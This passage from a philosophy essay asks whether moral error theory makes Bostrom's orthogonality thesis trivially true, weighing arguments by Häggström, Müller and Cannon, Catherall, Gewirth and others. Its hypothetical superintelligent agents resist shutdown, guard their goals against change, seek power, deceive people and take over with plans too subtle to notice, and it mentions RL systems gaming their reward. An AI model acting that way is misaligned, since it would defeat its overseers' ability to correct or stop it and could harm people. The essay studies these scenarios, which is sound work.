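5. So no sufficiently intelligent agent would pursue a final goal that conflicts with the moral facts.

If all this is true, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. Line 3 is the claim that moral facts motivate every mind that knows them. Line 4 is a stronger claim, since a person can be somewhat motivated to do the right thing and still not do it.

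Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It consists of moral realism, the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the objective morality is, and the claim that this knowledge compels the agent to act accordingly. (He calls the second part "moral cognitivism", but it is different from the cognitivism that error theorists accept.) It is a tall order because every part has to be true. Someone might give line 1 a probability of 60 per cent, line 2 a probability of 70 per cent if line 1 is true, line 3 a probability of 50 per cent if the first two are true, and line 4 a probability of 40 per cent if the rest are. The probability of the whole is then

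0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084,

or about 8 per cent. Someone who puts each figure at 90 per cent gets about 66 per cent, so a confident realist could still think the objection probably succeeds.

Dung reports from the 2020 PhilPapers survey that about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism and 41 per cent favoured motivational internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 6 and 41 per cent hold both views. Dung expects the overlap to be fairly small, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also reject line 4, because they think moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

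Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. He also points out that its truth might not protect us. If objective morality required maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine would spare one galaxy for human use.

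A 2025 forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, replaces the guarantees in lines 2 to 4 with tendencies. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it, so superintelligent agents would probably be moral. The post concedes that this doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser among the possible agents, and that other motives could outweigh the moral one. But we can't conclude that such agents would probably be moral without knowing how often that would happen. One commenter added that a machine might be clever enough to overpower humanity long before it was clever enough to discover the moral facts.

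*Against Coercion* (2026) makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align itself with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The second is that moral laws differ from physical ones because we can break them, and that we deserve praise and blame only because we can. But if moral agents can break moral laws, an AI that is a genuine moral agent could know the objective values and still violate them. If "genuine moral agent" means an agent that acts on those values, the first claim follows, but then we need another reason to think that an intelligent machine would be one.

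### Can an intelligent agent question its own goals?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) may contain the strongest published case against the possibility of an intelligent machine with a bad goal. Müller and Cannon accept Bostrom's thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But they think that people who worry about superintelligent machines also have in mind a general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could likewise come to see that paperclips aren't worth devoting a life to. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that far surpassed us in other kinds of thinking couldn't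 do the same.

Müller and Cannon think it doesn't help to imagine a machine with instrumental intelligence alone. A program that can only play Go is no threat. It becomes dangerous only when it can reason about things beyond the board, for example that it can't win if someone switches it off. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances, but can't conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They ask why it could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

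Häggström answers that the program could consider both ideas without concluding that they are true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. Similarly, whether the program would conclude that some things are more important than winning depends on whether this is true. If "important" means important for the program's own goal, the claim is false. If it means objectively important, Müller and Cannon need line 1 of the objection. They also need lines 3 and 4, because the program might agree that killing everyone would cause terrible suffering and still care only about Go.

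This seems to answer the charge that the line is arbitrary. A program that understands people well enough to bribe them will also know that stabbing them hurts. But Häggström denies that it must therefore care. Dung makes the same distinction when he says that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following their advice.

Häggström and Dung also think that an agent would usually have no motive to change its final goal. Suppose a machine devoted to maximizing paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Giving up its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. Bostrom lists preserving final goals among the aims that almost any intelligent agent would have, but he also lists exceptions. In Häggström's example, a more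 powerful machine offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip machine refuses. The paperclip machine agrees because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems were more worthwhile than paperclips and switch to protecting them. Häggström replied that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal, only the goal of making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that it can't. The concession also weakens the argument about standards. If a moral fact moved every mind that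 knew it, the machine would be moved without first consulting its old goal.

People do seem to change their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. The first is that our real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This isn't very convincing, since someone who grew up caring only about his family's honour may come to care about strangers for their own sake, and neither concern seems much like a biological drive.

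The second explanation is better. Engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score as high as possible on a measure they choose. This works with many different measures, and some systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing a video game as intended. If the measure determines a system's final goal, the goal and the skill come from different sources. Dung admits that nobody knows whether this would still be true of a system that can do a wide range of difficult things in the real world. Critics also dispute whether training a system on a score makes the score its goal. Similarly, natural selection favored those of our ancestors who had more descendants, yet people use contraception.

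Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees what is right without being moved by it. They ask whether such insight is possible, which is the dispute about line 3 again. They also ask whether a machine without motivation could be superintelligent or dangerous. This second question seems to be a mistake, because a machine without *moral* motivation could still be just as motivated to win at Go.

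### "Not obviously true"

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a LessWrong post, uses Parfit's example against Bostrom. It argues that if the man who ignores future Tuesdays were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. A machine millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. The blogger is about 85 per cent confident that moral realism is true and about 50 per cent confident in the orthogonality thesis.

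People often defend the thesis by saying that we can easily imagine an arbitrarily clever paperclip maximiser. The blogger replies that we can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything else but denies evolution, and that a few clever people really are like this. We should still expect a machine that can reason about anything to work out that evolution is true. A machine would also need a lot of mathematics to take over the world. If it could discover facts about numbers, which are not natural facts, the blogger thinks it could discover non-natural moral facts too.

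The comparison with a genius who denies evolution is a good reply to anyone who thinks that imagining a machine shows that it is likely. But the comparison is about beliefs, so at most it supports line 2. The genius is wrong about how the world is, whereas a paperclip maximiser might have no false beliefs and might even believe that paperclips are objectively worthless. The blogger says that a fully rational agent would pursue what it saw to be worthwhile. That may be true if "rational" includes responding properly to reasons, but Bostrom defined intelligence to exclude this.

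The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the blogger quotes, is more cautious. He argues that to deceive us, a paperclip maximiser would have to master human moral philosophy better than any human, yet never use that knowledge to question its goal. He thinks this is possible but not trivial. His unease is understandable, but it may come partly from a habit of associating intelligence with morality. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people infer from a machine's intelligence that it is morally competent and morally motivated. People who make this inference will find a brilliant but amoral machine implausible, whether or not such a machine is plausible.

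### Four ways to keep the thesis

Bostrom anticipated the objection. Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire would refute line 3, but Bostrom doesn't want the orthogonality thesis to depend on that view. He describes four ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs or moral facts do motivate people by themselves.

Line 4 is false if an agent might have some standing desire so strong that no moral belief could defeat it. An addict who steals from his mother may know that it is wrong, feel terrible about it and do it anyway. The LessWrong blogger replies that engineers train machines and can't simply write desires into them, and that people have overcome instincts such as disgust by thinking about them. Both claims are true, but natural selection didn't deliberately write our desires into us either, and some of them are very strong. Nor does people overcoming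 some desires show that every possible mind would overcome every desire. To defend line 4, a realist has to agree with Plato that knowledge of the good always overcomes contrary desires.

An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it, in which case line 2 is false. This should worry non-naturalists who think that moral facts have no effects. If the wrongness of burning a cat does nothing to explain why anyone burned it or was appalled, a machine could predict everything that happens without having any view about what is wrong. It needs calculus to steer a rocket, but it doesn't need to know whether the launch is wrong. It might still work out the moral facts from curiosity, but its skill at prediction and planning doesn't guarantee that it would.

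Naturalists can defend line 2 more easily. If an action's wrongness consists in what it does to people's welfare, a machine that understands people will know most of the relevant facts. But Brink and Railton think a person can know facts of this sort without being moved by them, so naturalists will find line 3 harder to defend.

**Minds unlike ours.** A machine might have nothing that worked like a belief or a desire, so it would have no moral beliefs to motivate it. Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals. This definition does not mention beliefs. Still, a machine that is good at prediction must contain something that represents how the world is, and it is natural to call that a belief. This may be the least useful of the four, because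 such machines are so hard to imagine.

Even if everyone who fully comprehends the moral facts is moved by them, an agent might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack some faculty needed for full comprehension. A colour-blind chemist can use instruments to predict which paints other people will call red without seeing the colour they see. Similarly, a machine might predict our moral opinions without fully comprehending the moral facts.

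Dung's account of internalism supports this last possibility. Consider a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow any of it. Strict internalists don't deny that he could exist, but they say he isn't sincerely making moral judgments, perhaps because he uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong". They would say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and goes on turning people into paperclips, but that doesn't mean the machine will stop. Internalism about judgments is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and we can't use it to predict what an intelligent machine will do.

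### Catherall's reply

In *The Domain of Orthogonality*, Catherall grants Bostrom's suggestion that an agent could lack the faculty for comprehending moral facts and still be highly intelligent. But he argues that this gap would limit the goals the agent could pursue well, just as colour blindness would hamper a painter but not a pianist. The "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would then cover a great many exceptions.

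He first applies this to Parfit's man, who would be very bad at minimising his lifetime suffering because he would keep scheduling agony for Tuesdays. This is a poor example, because a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays doesn't have the goal of minimising all his suffering, so he isn't failing at anything he wants to do.

Catherall's second example is more serious. He assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and that they move whoever knows them. He then adds two claims:

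1. Human behaviour depends so much on moral facts that nobody could predict it accurately without knowing them.
2. An agent has to predict human behaviour accurately if it is to be highly effective at achieving goals that affect people.

A machine that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would meet fierce resistance, so it would need to know how people would behave. Learning this would also teach it the moral facts, which would motivate it to change its plans. A superintelligent agent that harms humans would therefore be impossible. A superintelligence that wanted to calculate the digits of pi, and could do so without affecting anyone, would still be possible.

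The weak point is the first claim. To predict what people will do, a machine needs to know what they *believe* is wrong, and it can know this without sharing their beliefs. An anthropologist can predict that villagers will wash after touching an object they regard as impure without believing in impurity herself. Catherall could reply that people also face situations for which they have no settled rule. The best way to predict a good mathematician's answer to a new problem is to solve it, and perhaps the best way to predict thoughtful people's answers to a new moral problem is to find the right answer. But this works only to the extent that people get moral questions right. Where they disagree or are all mistaken, the machine would do better to study their upbringing and interests.

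Catherall has doubts about the argument himself and introduces it with a warning about motivated reasoning. He suspects that the implicit knowledge a machine needs for prediction might not be the kind that motivates anyone. He also lists cases in which the machine would not need to predict us. Its plan might be too subtle for anyone to notice, or so remote that people would notice only when it was too late. The machine might also be so powerful that nothing we did would make a difference. Catherall concludes that, if anyone is going to build a superintelligence, it may be safer to do so while people are still in charge, because it would then have to understand human morality to take over.

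## Whether the error theory makes the orthogonality thesis trivially true

Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis at length, but remarked that a moral anti-realist "could find it too evident to need defending". If nothing is objectively worth doing, a clever machine can't discover that paperclips are worthless, so nothing seems to stop it from wanting them above everything else.

The thesis can also look trivial for a reason that has nothing to do with ethics. On one classical picture, a rational agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number, U(*o*), for how much it wants that outcome. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

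EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

The agent's knowledge goes into the probabilities P, and its goals go into U. Anyone who built a machine this way could replace U and leave the rest unchanged, so Armstrong says the thesis would be "trivially true" of such machines. He doesn't rely on this, because many systems, including human beings and neural networks, have no separate component for goals. The argument is about how an engineer might build a mind, and a moral realist could accept it. The error theorist would need to derive the same result from the absence of moral facts.

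Even if the error theory protects the orthogonality thesis from one objection, it does not make AI safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats orthogonality as one premise in an argument for catastrophe. The argument also requires that agents with most final goals tend to seek power, and that people will find it hard to give a machine the goals they want it to have. The error theory is relevant only to the orthogonality premise, and there it removes a reason for optimism. Häggström thinks the possibility that moral knowledge might restrain a machine lowers the risk of catastrophe, though not to zero, but an error theorist can't count on that reduction.

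### What the error theory removes

The objection from moral facts depends on four claims: that there are moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent would know them, that knowing them would motivate it, and that this motive would override its others. If the error theory is true, the first claim is false, so the objection fails however plausible the other three are.

But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The objector concluded that no sufficiently intelligent agent would pursue a final goal that conflicts with the moral facts. On the error theory this is vacuously true, since no goal conflicts with facts that don't exist, so it excludes no goals. An opponent of the orthogonality thesis who accepts the error theory therefore has to describe the excluded goals directly, for example by claiming that no highly intelligent agent could want to make paperclips out of people.

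Dung proposes that an objection of this kind undermines the orthogonality thesis only if it shows that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has certain final goals. The test doesn't require the objection to involve morality. The error theory would make the thesis trivially true only if no objection could pass this test without moral facts, and there are several ways one might.

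### Facts that move without demanding anything

The error theory could be true even if the orthogonality thesis were false. Suppose that no mind could understand agony without wanting to prevent it, and that no mind could predict people well without understanding agony. A machine clever enough to defeat us would then want to spare us pain, even if agony gave no one a reason to prevent it. False moral beliefs could have a similar effect if every highly intelligent mind were bound to form them, though an error theorist would expect such a mind to recognize that they were false.

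So the error theory doesn't logically imply the orthogonality thesis, but the example is far-fetched. A skilled torturer needs to understand pain to inflict it, and his understanding doesn't stop him. People like him are the best evidence against the example, and a realist can use this evidence as easily as an error theorist.

### Aims built into agency

Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai's work on the morality of machines starts from an argument in Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must respect the freedom and well-being of everyone else who acts. In outline:

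1. I act for a purpose, and I regard that purpose as good.
2. I couldn't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is that I act for purposes.
6. So I must accept that everyone else who acts for purposes has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. If he was right, a machine that wants paperclips must respect our freedom as well as its own.

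Gewirth reasons from the agent's point of view. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), he took his conclusions to express judgments that "all agents necessarily make". An error theorist could therefore accept the whole argument and add that the judgments are untrue, so that every agent must make the same mistake. I think the clearest case in which the error theory would be true and the orthogonality thesis false is one where this mistake controls what agents do.

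Her better reply is to reject the fourth step. A chess player needs to keep her king safe but doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Likewise, a machine can need electricity, want us to leave it switched on, and take precautions against us without believing that we would wrong it by switching it off. If it did claim a right and then noticed that consistency required it to grant us the same right, it could drop the claim. The 2019 paper used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to assess Gewirth's argument. Such a check can establish that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but not that a paperclip machine has to accept them.

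Other philosophers have looked for aims that every agent has. David Velleman thinks all action aims at making the agent intelligible to herself, and Christine Korsgaard thinks we constitute ourselves as agents by acting. Both are constitutivists, who hold that some norms govern us simply because we are agents. *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* (2009) explains the idea with chess. Someone who systematically ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, but the rules bind her only if she has a good enough reason to play.

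David Enoch objects that the same is true of agency. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* describes his "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever features are supposed to make something an agent. Enoch asks what reason anyone has to be an agent rather than a shmagent. One reply is that agency is inescapable, since anyone who seriously considers the question is already deliberating, as agents do. The error theorist can answer that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well, just as being unable to leave the army doesn't give a conscript a reason to be a good soldier.

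This defends the error theory, but it doesn't help the orthogonality thesis. If every agent had a certain aim, it would influence what they all did, whether or not they had any reason to pursue it. To defend the thesis, the error theorist needs to deny that every highly intelligent system has the aim. The shmagent is useful here too. If nothing without the aim counts as an agent, a machine without it could still predict, plan and turn people into paperclips, and we would have to call it something else. Bostrom allows for this when he suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral term.

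A constitutivist could reply that no system could plan well without the aim. This is fairly plausible for Velleman's aim, because a planner has to predict its own future actions. But such a modest aim excludes very little, since a machine that makes paperclips and knows that it does so may understand itself perfectly. *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* reports a related concern from Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder that the features that make something an agent may not be enough to yield specific norms. The more moral content a constitutivist puts into the aim, the harder it is to believe that every good planner has that aim.

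Joyce's argument for the error theory relies on the claim that well-informed people who reason correctly can still want different things. Anyone who accepts this claim already accepts much of what the orthogonality thesis requires. But the claim is a premise of Joyce's argument, so it supports the thesis whether or not the argument succeeds.

### Goals that do not last

Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström imagines an agent's final goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys the moral facts, the goal can settle at only one point. Häggström points out that there could also be a handful of such points, or none, in which case the goal would keep changing forever.

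The error theory does not rule out intelligent agents converging on the same goals. Marbles dropped anywhere in a basin roll to the bottom, though nobody thinks they ought to be there. Goals could similarly converge because of how reflection or competition works. According to Armstrong, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that any AI that satisfied some mild constraints would tend towards particular moralities. *Against Coercion* likewise suggests that an AI might adopt values that evolved in human beings rather than discover objective ones.

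Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes a kind of moral reflection that could go on without moral facts, in which an AI critically examines its own moral framework and revises it when it finds inconsistencies. Lu compares this to John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. An AI could make a moral outlook consistent even if nothing in it were true, just as someone can remove contradictions from the chronology of the Sherlock Holmes stories even though Holmes never lived. It is much less clear that this would lead an AI away from paperclips, because wanting as many paperclips as possible is already about as consistent as a goal can be. Human values need far more revision to become consistent, since some of them, such as honesty and tact, can conflict.

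The orthogonality thesis could be true even if highly intelligent minds tended to lose certain goals. Armstrong says explicitly that he is discussing which agents could exist, not how their goals would change. Strictly, then, a highly intelligent machine that wanted to make paperclips only briefly would be enough. But if every such machine soon lost that goal, the thesis would be true but would give little warning about AI.

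Defenders of the thesis usually reply that a machine would protect its goals, since losing them would mean fewer paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because it never neglects a goal while it has it. A machine that loses interest in paperclips at midnight pursues them until then, and afterward has no need to pursue them because it no longer wants them.

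This seems right about a goal that simply disappears, but it is less convincing when the machine foresees the change. At noon the machine still wants as many paperclips as possible, so if it could prevent the midnight change by pressing a button, failing to press it would serve that goal poorly. But a machine can't act to prevent a change it doesn't foresee. The reply about protecting goals therefore gives some reason to expect a machine's goals to last, but no guarantee, and the error theory doesn't strengthen that reply.

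Training might also limit a machine's goals. Dung notes that a system won't learn if rewards are too rare, and there may be stricter limits on what training could produce a very capable system. Perhaps only systems rewarded for cooperating with people would learn enough to become very capable, and all of them would come to value cooperation. This would be a discovery about learning, and it would surprise an error theorist no more than anybody else. It would threaten the claim that engineers could build a very capable machine with almost any goal more than the claim that such a machine is possible.

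### Denying moral reasons or all categorical reasons

An objector might argue, without appealing to morality, that pleasure is objectively worth pursuing. The LessWrong blogger who doubts the orthogonality thesis claims that an extremely intelligent machine would recognize this and stop pursuing paperclips. The error theorist's answer depends on whether she denies all objective values or only moral ones.

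A purely moral error theorist could think that no action is morally wrong but that everyone has a categorical reason to avoid agony in their own future. She could then agree with Parfit that a man who doesn't care about his agony on future Tuesdays is irrational. This lets the objector rebuild the argument with prudence in place of morality. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would know that its own future agony matters on every day of the week, this knowledge would motivate it, and that motive would outweigh its others. It would follow that no highly intelligent agent could be indifferent to its agony on future Tuesdays. The purely moral error theory gives no reason to reject any step of this argument. Neither does Rowland's milder theory, which allows that pain can give everyone a categorical reason.

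Olson can reject the new argument at its first step, because he denies that there are *any* irreducibly normative reasons. Lillehammer attributes a similar view to Bernard Williams, who rejected all claims that people have reasons regardless of their desires, and therefore rejected claims about moral reasons of that kind. A purely moral error theorist can't infer from the absence of moral reasons of that kind that there are no such reasons at all.

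Unlike a purely moral error theorist, Olson also doesn't have to decide whether "pleasure is worth pursuing, whoever feels it" is a moral claim, which isn't obvious. But even his theory covers only reasons. If pleasure were irresistible to any mind that could feel it, he could agree that every such mind pursues it and still deny that anything counts in favour of doing so.

### Realists who accept the thesis

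The orthogonality thesis is not in itself an anti-realist doctrine, though people sometimes treat it as one. Ignoring a fact doesn't make it less true, as with smokers who ignore the facts about their lungs. So if a brilliant machine cared only about paperclips and ignored the wrongness of killing, that would be evidence against moral facts only if moral facts would have to motivate everyone who knew them.

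Philosophers with very different views about ethics can therefore accept the thesis.

| View | Why a brilliant machine might still turn us into paperclips |
|---|---|
| Error theory | It has no moral facts to discover. |
| Noncognitivism | Moral judgments express attitudes, and the machine doesn't share ours. |
| Finlay's relativism | It knows that killing us frustrates certain ends, but those are not its ends. |
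| Brink's realism | It knows that killing us is wrong and doesn't care. |
| Realism with a weak moral motive | It feels some pull against killing us but wants paperclips more. |

Four of these five views are incompatible with the error theory, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't require it. Brink's view is the most important here because it allows moral facts to be fully objective. Railton is a similar kind of realist, but his suggestion that moral sensitivity and intelligence develop together doesn't follow from his realism. An error theorist could find it just as plausible if she described the sensitivity as concern for other people's welfare rather than knowledge of moral facts.

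### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, offers realists another reason to accept the thesis. Williamson thinks we often state mind-independent normative truths and know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, and even calls this kind of realism cheap, but he argues that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

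He imagines two communities. People in the first use "ought" for one property, and in that sense they ought to kill one person to save five. People in the second use a similar word, "ought*", for a different property, and they ought* not to kill the one. Both properties exist, and both communities may know everything about each. They needn't disagree about any fact, but the first community will kill and the second won't.

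Suppose someone knows both sets of facts. She ought to kill the one and ought* not to, and she has to decide which to go by. Telling her that she ought to go by what she ought to do doesn't help, because she also ought* to go by what she ought* to do. Clarke-Doane thinks the same problem arises for "rational", "good" and "most reason", because each has a similar counterpart.

One reply Clarke-Doane considers is that the property we call "ought" is more natural than its rival, in the sense that mass is more natural than being either heavy or purple. He answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more fundamental property because all the foods it likes contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. And if "natural" is itself a normative word,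 it will have a rival too, "natural*".

Another reply is that there is no such property as ought*. Clarke-Doane says we could still ask whether to consult the property we have. A third reply is that knowing what one ought to do *is* settling what to do. He responds that if "settles" names a relation between facts, that relation has a rival too, and if it expresses a commitment, then the commitment closed the question, not the knowledge. He concludes that only noncognitivists avoid the problem, because for them deciding what one ought to do just is deciding what to do, which ends in an intention.

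We can apply this to a machine by saying that it "clip-ought" to do whatever would lead to the most paperclips. The machine may know both that it ought to spare us and that it clip-ought to melt us down. A realist will object that "clip-ought" is only an invented label for counting paperclips, and so can't override what one really ought to do. This seems a fair point about human beings, who already make decisions by asking what they ought to do. It is weaker when applied to a machine that already decides by asking what would produce the most paperclips, since "ought" is the label that is foreign to how it decides.

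Clarke-Doane insists that his argument is about deliberation, not motivation. It doesn't refute the claim that moral knowledge motivates every mind, because such knowledge might always motivate a mind without settling the question of what to do. But it weakens a natural explanation of that claim, which is that anyone who knows what she ought to do has nothing left to decide. If Clarke-Doane is right, a realist who believes that no intelligent machine could ignore the moral facts needs another explanation.

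### Our world and other possible worlds

Bostrom's graph plots logically possible agents, whereas Mackie argued about what the actual world contains. An error theory that is only contingently true might therefore show less about the orthogonality thesis than one that is necessarily true.

Brown, in *The Possibility of Morality*, separates two claims that an error theorist might make. The narrower is that there are no moral facts in any possible world exactly like ours in all non-moral respects. The broader is that there are none in any possible world. He thinks Mackie's arguments support only the narrower claim. If we can explain moral beliefs here without moral facts, we can explain them the same way in an exact duplicate of our world. But Mackie's arguments don't exclude a remote world in which, for example, a god has made certain things to-be-pursued.

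Brown says the same of Joyce's argument, because in a world where everyone cared equally about everyone, people's desires might well converge. Streumer and Don Loeb, however, are committed to the broader claim. Loeb thinks that moral words may commit their users both to objectivity and to its denial, in which case the words could not refer to anything in any world.

How much this matters depends on what Bostrom means by saying that intelligence and final goals "can freely vary". If he means that intelligence never limits an agent's goals in any possible world, the narrower error theory does not establish the thesis. In a world that contained Plato's Good, perhaps no sufficiently wise machine could want paperclips. But Bostrom explains the phrase by saying that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. That requires only that each combination occur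 in some possible world, and a world without moral facts would do. The objector would then have to claim that moral facts exist in every world where a brilliant paperclip machine could exist. Many realists would accept this claim, because they think basic moral principles are necessary if they are true at all.

Brown's argument still leaves a small gap. Our world contains no superintelligent paperclip machine, so a world with one isn't an exact duplicate of ours, and the argument doesn't apply to it. An error theorist can fill the gap by pointing out that building such a machine would not change the best explanation of human moral beliefs. It would also be very strange if switching one on brought moral facts into existence.

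Christian Coons argued from the possibility of moral facts to their existence. If there could be moral facts in a world exactly like ours in other respects, and moral facts depend entirely on the other facts, then there must be moral facts here too. Brown replies that this begs the question, because the error theorist's arguments, if they are sound, already show that no such world has moral facts. His reply seems right, but it means the error theorist can't say that moral facts might have existed in a world just like this one, though she can say that they might have existed in a very different one.

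The orthogonality thesis wouldn't be trivially true even if the error theory were necessarily true. If every mind that understood agony were moved by it, or if Gewirth's argument worked, intelligent agents couldn't have certain goals in any possible world, even though no possible world contained moral facts.

### A calculation

Some invented figures show how much depends on the error theory. Ana and Ben both start with a credence of 80 per cent that there are moral facts. Ana gives each of the remaining three claims in the objection a credence of 50 per cent, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Ben gives each of them 90 per cent. Their credences that the objection succeeds are

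Ana: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

Ben: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58.

Both also think that if the objection fails, there is a 10 per cent chance that something else refutes the thesis, such as an aim built into agency or a limit on what training can produce. Ana's credence that the thesis is false is therefore

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.19.

They both read Olson and halve their credence in moral facts to 40 per cent. Later they become certain that there are none.

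| Credence in moral facts | Ana: objection succeeds | Ana: thesis false | Ben: objection succeeds | Ben: thesis false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 19% | 58% | 62% |
| 40% | 5% | 14.5% | 29% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If Ana and Ben each halve their credence in moral facts, their credence in the objection halves too. This lowers Ana's credence only a little, because she already doubted the rest of the objection, but it lowers Ben's a lot. Neither falls below 10 per cent, because their remaining doubts have nothing to do with moral facts.

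Each figure after the first has to be conditional on the earlier claims, because the claims may be related. Multiplying the survey shares that Dung reports for realism and internalism gives about 27 per cent, but probably fewer specialists hold both views, since realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

The figures also depend on why Ana gives up moral facts. Olson's argument gives her no reason to change her view of what moral facts would do if they existed, so only her first figure changes. Suppose Mackie instead persuades her that no fact moves every mind that knows it. She must then also give up the claim that moral knowledge would move every intelligent agent, and she can stop worrying that understanding agony might move them all. The 10 per cent she assigns to other obstacles might fall to 6 per cent, and her credence that the thesis is false would fall with it. But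 that reduction would come from Mackie's premise about motives, which she could have accepted while still believing in moral facts.

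## Whether moral concern survives the loss of moral facts

Someone can be certain that there are no moral facts and still be appalled by a machine that turns people into paperclips. Olson and Joyce deny that any fact gives every agent a reason to act, and Mackie denies that any fact moves every mind that knows it. Both claims leave open how many people actually care about something, and how much.

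Mackie's denial amounts to this:

For every fact, some possible mind could know it and remain unmoved.

People sometimes hear something much stronger:

For every fact, every mind that knows it remains unmoved.

Something can move people without moving every possible mind. Most people who hear a child scream will run to help, even if some possible mind would feel nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) observes that moral judgments typically move people to some degree, though people do not always do what they think they ought to. An error theorist can accept this as psychology. But someone who becomes an error theorist may stop making moral judgments, and she then needs to know how much of her concern depended on them.

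### Mackie's plan to make a morality

Mackie thought that a person's moral views were completely independent of her view about whether values are objective. According to Moberger, Mackie wrote that a man could hold strong and thoroughly conventional moral views while believing that they were "simply attitudes and policies with regard to conduct". This seems logically right, but a change of mind about objectivity can still affect someone's moral views. Someone who condemns gambling only because he thinks it is against the nature of things may stop minding it once he thinks that the nature of things forbids nothing, while someone who condemns it because his brother lost his house will probably keep condemning it.

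Mackie concluded that, because there are no objective values to find, "we have to decide what moral views to adopt". He hoped that people could argue out concrete moral issues without appealing to "mythical" objective values. The decision need not be arbitrary, because some policies are better than others at serving what he took to be morality's main purpose, which is to make up for people's limited sympathies.

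He illustrates the job with two soldiers, Tom and Dan, who hold neighbouring posts against an enemy advance. Some invented figures for Tom's chance of survival show their predicament:

| | Dan stays | Dan runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays | 60% | 10% |
| Tom runs | 80% | 30% |

Tom and Dan are each more likely to survive by running, whatever the other does. If both care only about their own survival, both run, and each has a 30 per cent chance of surviving instead of the 60 per cent he would have had if both had stayed. Mackie points out that they would be better off chained to their posts, and that a tradition of honour and loyalty can take the place of the chains. This works only if the soldiers care about loyalty, but it doesn't require any fact that desertion is wrong.

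### What error theorists recommend

Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, calls the problem of what to do with moral talk after accepting the error theory the "what next?" question. Most error theorists can ask this question even though they deny moral obligations, because they accept hypothetical reasons and can ask which policy would best serve what people want. Even Streumer, who does not accept such reasons, could ask what the results of each policy would be.

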